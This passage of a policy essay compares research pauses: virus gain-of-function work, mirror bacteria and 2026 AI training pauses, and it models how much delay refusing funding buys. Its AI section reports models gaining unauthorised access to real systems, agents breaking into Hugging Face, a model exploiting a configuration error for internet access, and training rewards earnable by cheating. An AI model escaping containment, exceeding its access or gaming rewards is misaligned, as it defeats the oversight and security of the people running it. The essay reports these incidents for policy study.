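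Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that NIH's director, Francis Collins, later said the pause had affected 21 studies and that officials funded ten of them through case-by-case exemptions. Nearly half of the work therefore resumed before the policy ended. The original definition may have been too broad, or officials may have granted exemptions too generously, but these numbers alone aren't enough to tell which.

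A three-year funding pause moved the group led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka, a virologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to safer experiments, but he did not give up on the riskier ones. In 2014 he already had approval for further studies of how bird flu spreads, and he wrote to NPR (2014) that a prolonged pause would slow improvements in vaccines and antiviral drugs. During the pause, his group used a system without live virus to look for changes that help a bird-flu enzyme work in mammalian cells. When funding became available again in December 2017, he told CIDRAP (*Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*) that the team would now propose testing how the changes it had found affect the virus's replication.

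The pause also affected some American-funded research abroad. Ron Fouchier, a virologist in the Netherlands, had to put approved bird-flu studies on hold and hoped to resubmit them in 2017. But the policy did not cover privately funded experiments, and the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch argued that it should.

Officials used the pause to write rules. Government advisers commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits, and HHS produced a six-page framework with eight criteria for funding decisions. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins welcomed parts of the framework but would have liked to see it working before the pause ended.

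### Bacteria that nobody has made

A mirror bacterium would be built from mirror images of the molecules that known life uses, so immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it. In December 2024 a group of prominent scientists warned against making one in a *Science* article, published with a 299-page technical report. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that several of them had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal but changed their minds while studying the risks.

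Nobody has made mirror life yet, but that isn't evidence that restraint works. The group that warned about it in 2024 thought it was at least a decade away, and Glickstein (2026) writes in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to develop it in ten to 30 years. The better evidence is that people who had wanted to build it decided not to.

Scientists could hold back from creating mirror life without giving up much. They object to a complete organism that can reproduce, and individual mirror molecules are useful in medicine without one, partly because the body breaks them down slowly. Nobody's income depends on such an organism yet. Even so, Ireland (2026) reports in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* that preventing it is proving harder than the broad agreement against it would suggest. According to RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories*, part of the difficulty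 is that nobody has an established way to decide which research leading to mirror life to restrict and which to monitor. The July 2026 US policy denies federal money for creating the organism, but many of the earlier steps have other uses.

Some people may also disagree about the danger. kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that scientific advisers to the UN secretary-general issued their own warning in 2026, while British advisers pointed out that reversed molecules might also make it harder for a mirror bacterium to infect ordinary cells. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises a strategy from RAND, which expects that some scientists may go ahead, perhaps because they think they can control the risk. Because the materials are available worldwide, RAND recommends that the United States work with China from the start. A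 ban among allies alone might provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

### The AI training pauses of 2026

AI companies have also stopped some of their own work, with much more money at stake. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company then paused some reinforcement learning (training by reward) for unreleased models. It suspended the higher-risk environments (the sets of tasks and tools that models practise on) for several weeks while engineers built a program to detect escape attempts. By 31 August most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting manual review or a better detector.

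Anthropic had already practised this kind of sorting. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. Staff flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for faults, such as rewards a model could earn by cheating, and reinstated them only after repairs. However, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

OpenAI stopped more work after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July. Forlini (2026) reported the company's response in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. The company also held back its largest planned run while it tested its safeguards in smaller ones. It said the new security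 work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring alone added about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored systems.

In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, found and fixed several previously unknown flaws, and resumed training on 1 October. Outsiders have confirmed only some of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses during an earlier review and had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

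The companies paused after incidents, when the models already existed, so none of these pauses was a screen at the selection stage. They worried more about what the models might do without permission than about misuse by customers, and they planned to resume work towards the same abilities once the training was safer. But the pauses show that a company can stop one class of work while the rest continues, because it controls the computers and can tell which jobs are running. They don't show that a company would give up a profitable research direction for years while its rivals pursued it. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wanted international coordination partly for that reason.

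### Comparing the cases

| Case | How narrow | Groups able to do it | Scarce materials | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography, from 1975 | Broad, with no clear edge | A few dozen researchers | None | Modest but growing |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Two kinds of experiment | A small but growing number of laboratories | Some enzymes and DNA carriers, soon widely shared | Little at first |
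| Virus research, 2014–17 | Certain changes to three kinds of virus | Few, with secure laboratories | Live viruses and secure facilities | Mostly public grants |
| Mirror bacteria, from 2024 | One kind of organism | None yet | Mirror molecules, which people can make anywhere with the skills | Almost none |
| AI training, 2026 | Certain runs and environments | A few leading companies | Very large amounts of computing power | Enormous |

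Restraint seems to have worked best where people could say exactly what they wanted to stop. Pierce's examples of voluntary censorship support this. American newspapers broadly complied with a short wartime code from after 1941 that named particular kinds of military information. A similar scheme in the First World War largely failed because publications that hadn't joined printed the censored material. But we can't tell from five cases which of the four conditions matters most, especially since narrow requests also tended to involve work with little money in it.

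A funder with an AI proposal can still ask which case it most resembles. The genome model in the sample proposals somewhat resembles the virus research, since it depends on particular data and relatively few teams have the expertise. The cheaper way to train language models is closer to cryptography.

### Where the work goes instead

The number of other groups affects the delay more than one might expect. Suppose that *n* equally good teams are working independently towards the same result and that each succeeds at an average rate of λ times a year. The average wait for the first success is 1/(*n*λ) years. Stopping one team lengthens it by

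1/((*n* − 1)λ) − 1/(*n*λ) = 1/(*n*(*n* − 1)λ)

If λ, the rate at which each team makes the discovery, is 0.1 per year and there are two teams, stopping one adds five years to the average wait. If there are ten teams, stopping one adds about 40 days. The delay shrinks roughly with the square of the number of teams, so holding back one team makes little difference when many others are working on the same problem.

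Teams are rarely equal, and a funder may have the leader's application. If that team's rate is 0.5 a year and each of nine rivals has a rate of 0.05, stopping the leader delays the result by about 14 months on average. That assumes the leader stays stopped. If it finds a private sponsor after three months, the refusal delays the result by three months at most.

Work can move to private laboratories, as it might have done after 2014, or to another country, as Harvard's insulin experiments did. It can also move to open projects, where volunteers share code and no single funder has influence. Public funders have little influence over the most advanced AI models because companies fund those themselves. A funder that turned down a university project on reasoning would not affect a company's own work on the same idea, and might not know about it.

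Research held back in one place doesn't always move to another, however. Moving takes time, and some researchers will change subject rather than look for new money. Public funders also have more influence over certain inputs than over finished models. Measurements of how dangerous viruses behave, for example, come largely from laboratories that depend on public grants, and if nobody produces the data, a company can't replace them by buying more computers. Limiting the collection of new data is therefore more promising than limiting a training method, at least until models can do without the data.

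### What a delay is worth

A delay helps only if someone uses it and it is long enough for what they have to do. Seven months were enough for biologists to agree on precautions, and 11 days let OpenAI repair some of its systems. But Wallerstein reports that in 1982 the NSA was designing codes and equipment to stay in use until 2030, while some of its existing equipment dated from soon after the Second World War. A 60-day hold on a paper did very little for an agency that replaced its equipment so slowly.

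The same comparison applies to AI. Suppose that hospitals need 20 months to replace all their vulnerable software and work at a steady pace. The 40-day delay from stopping one team in ten would let them replace another 7 per cent of the software before the attacks became possible, and the 14-month delay from stopping a clear leader another 70 per cent. In both cases someone has to tell the hospitals what to prepare for, and a funder that only rejects the application is unlikely to do so.

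A delay also postpones the benefits. Kawaoka's warning about vaccines was reasonable, but he was defending his own research, and nobody has established how much the pause delayed any vaccine. Lipsitch thought that such experiments had done almost nothing to prepare the world for pandemics. If he was right, the loss was small.

Holding back research has an unusual advantage for mirror bacteria, because a rule that takes effect only when the danger appears could come too late. RAND warns in its strategy that there may be few reliable signs that someone is close to creating them, and that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. AI developers usually get more warning, since they can test each version of a model before they build a stronger one.

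### The research that didn't happen

Nobody can observe what scientists would have done without a pause. The 1974 request may have prevented an accident, or the postponed experiments may have been harmless, as many biologists later thought. If the NSA had never intervened, Rivest might have started his project a year earlier and found nothing more than he did. The record is also skewed towards publicly announced restraint, because laboratories that quietly drop a dangerous idea or quietly continue with it leave little evidence.

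Officials exempted ten studies from the 2014 pause and held back 11, but comparing what the two groups later discovered would not show what the pause caused, even if the difference were large. Officials chose the exemptions deliberately, so the groups probably differed in risk and usefulness from the start.

AI funders could collect better evidence than this with little effort. For each project they refused, they could check two and four years later whether the same team or another had done the work, who had paid for it, and whether the results were public. They could do the same for projects they had narrowly approved. If most of the refused work appeared elsewhere within a year, a funder would know that refusal caused very little delay, and could put more effort into setting conditions on the projects it approved. These checks would still miss work that companies or governments did in secret.
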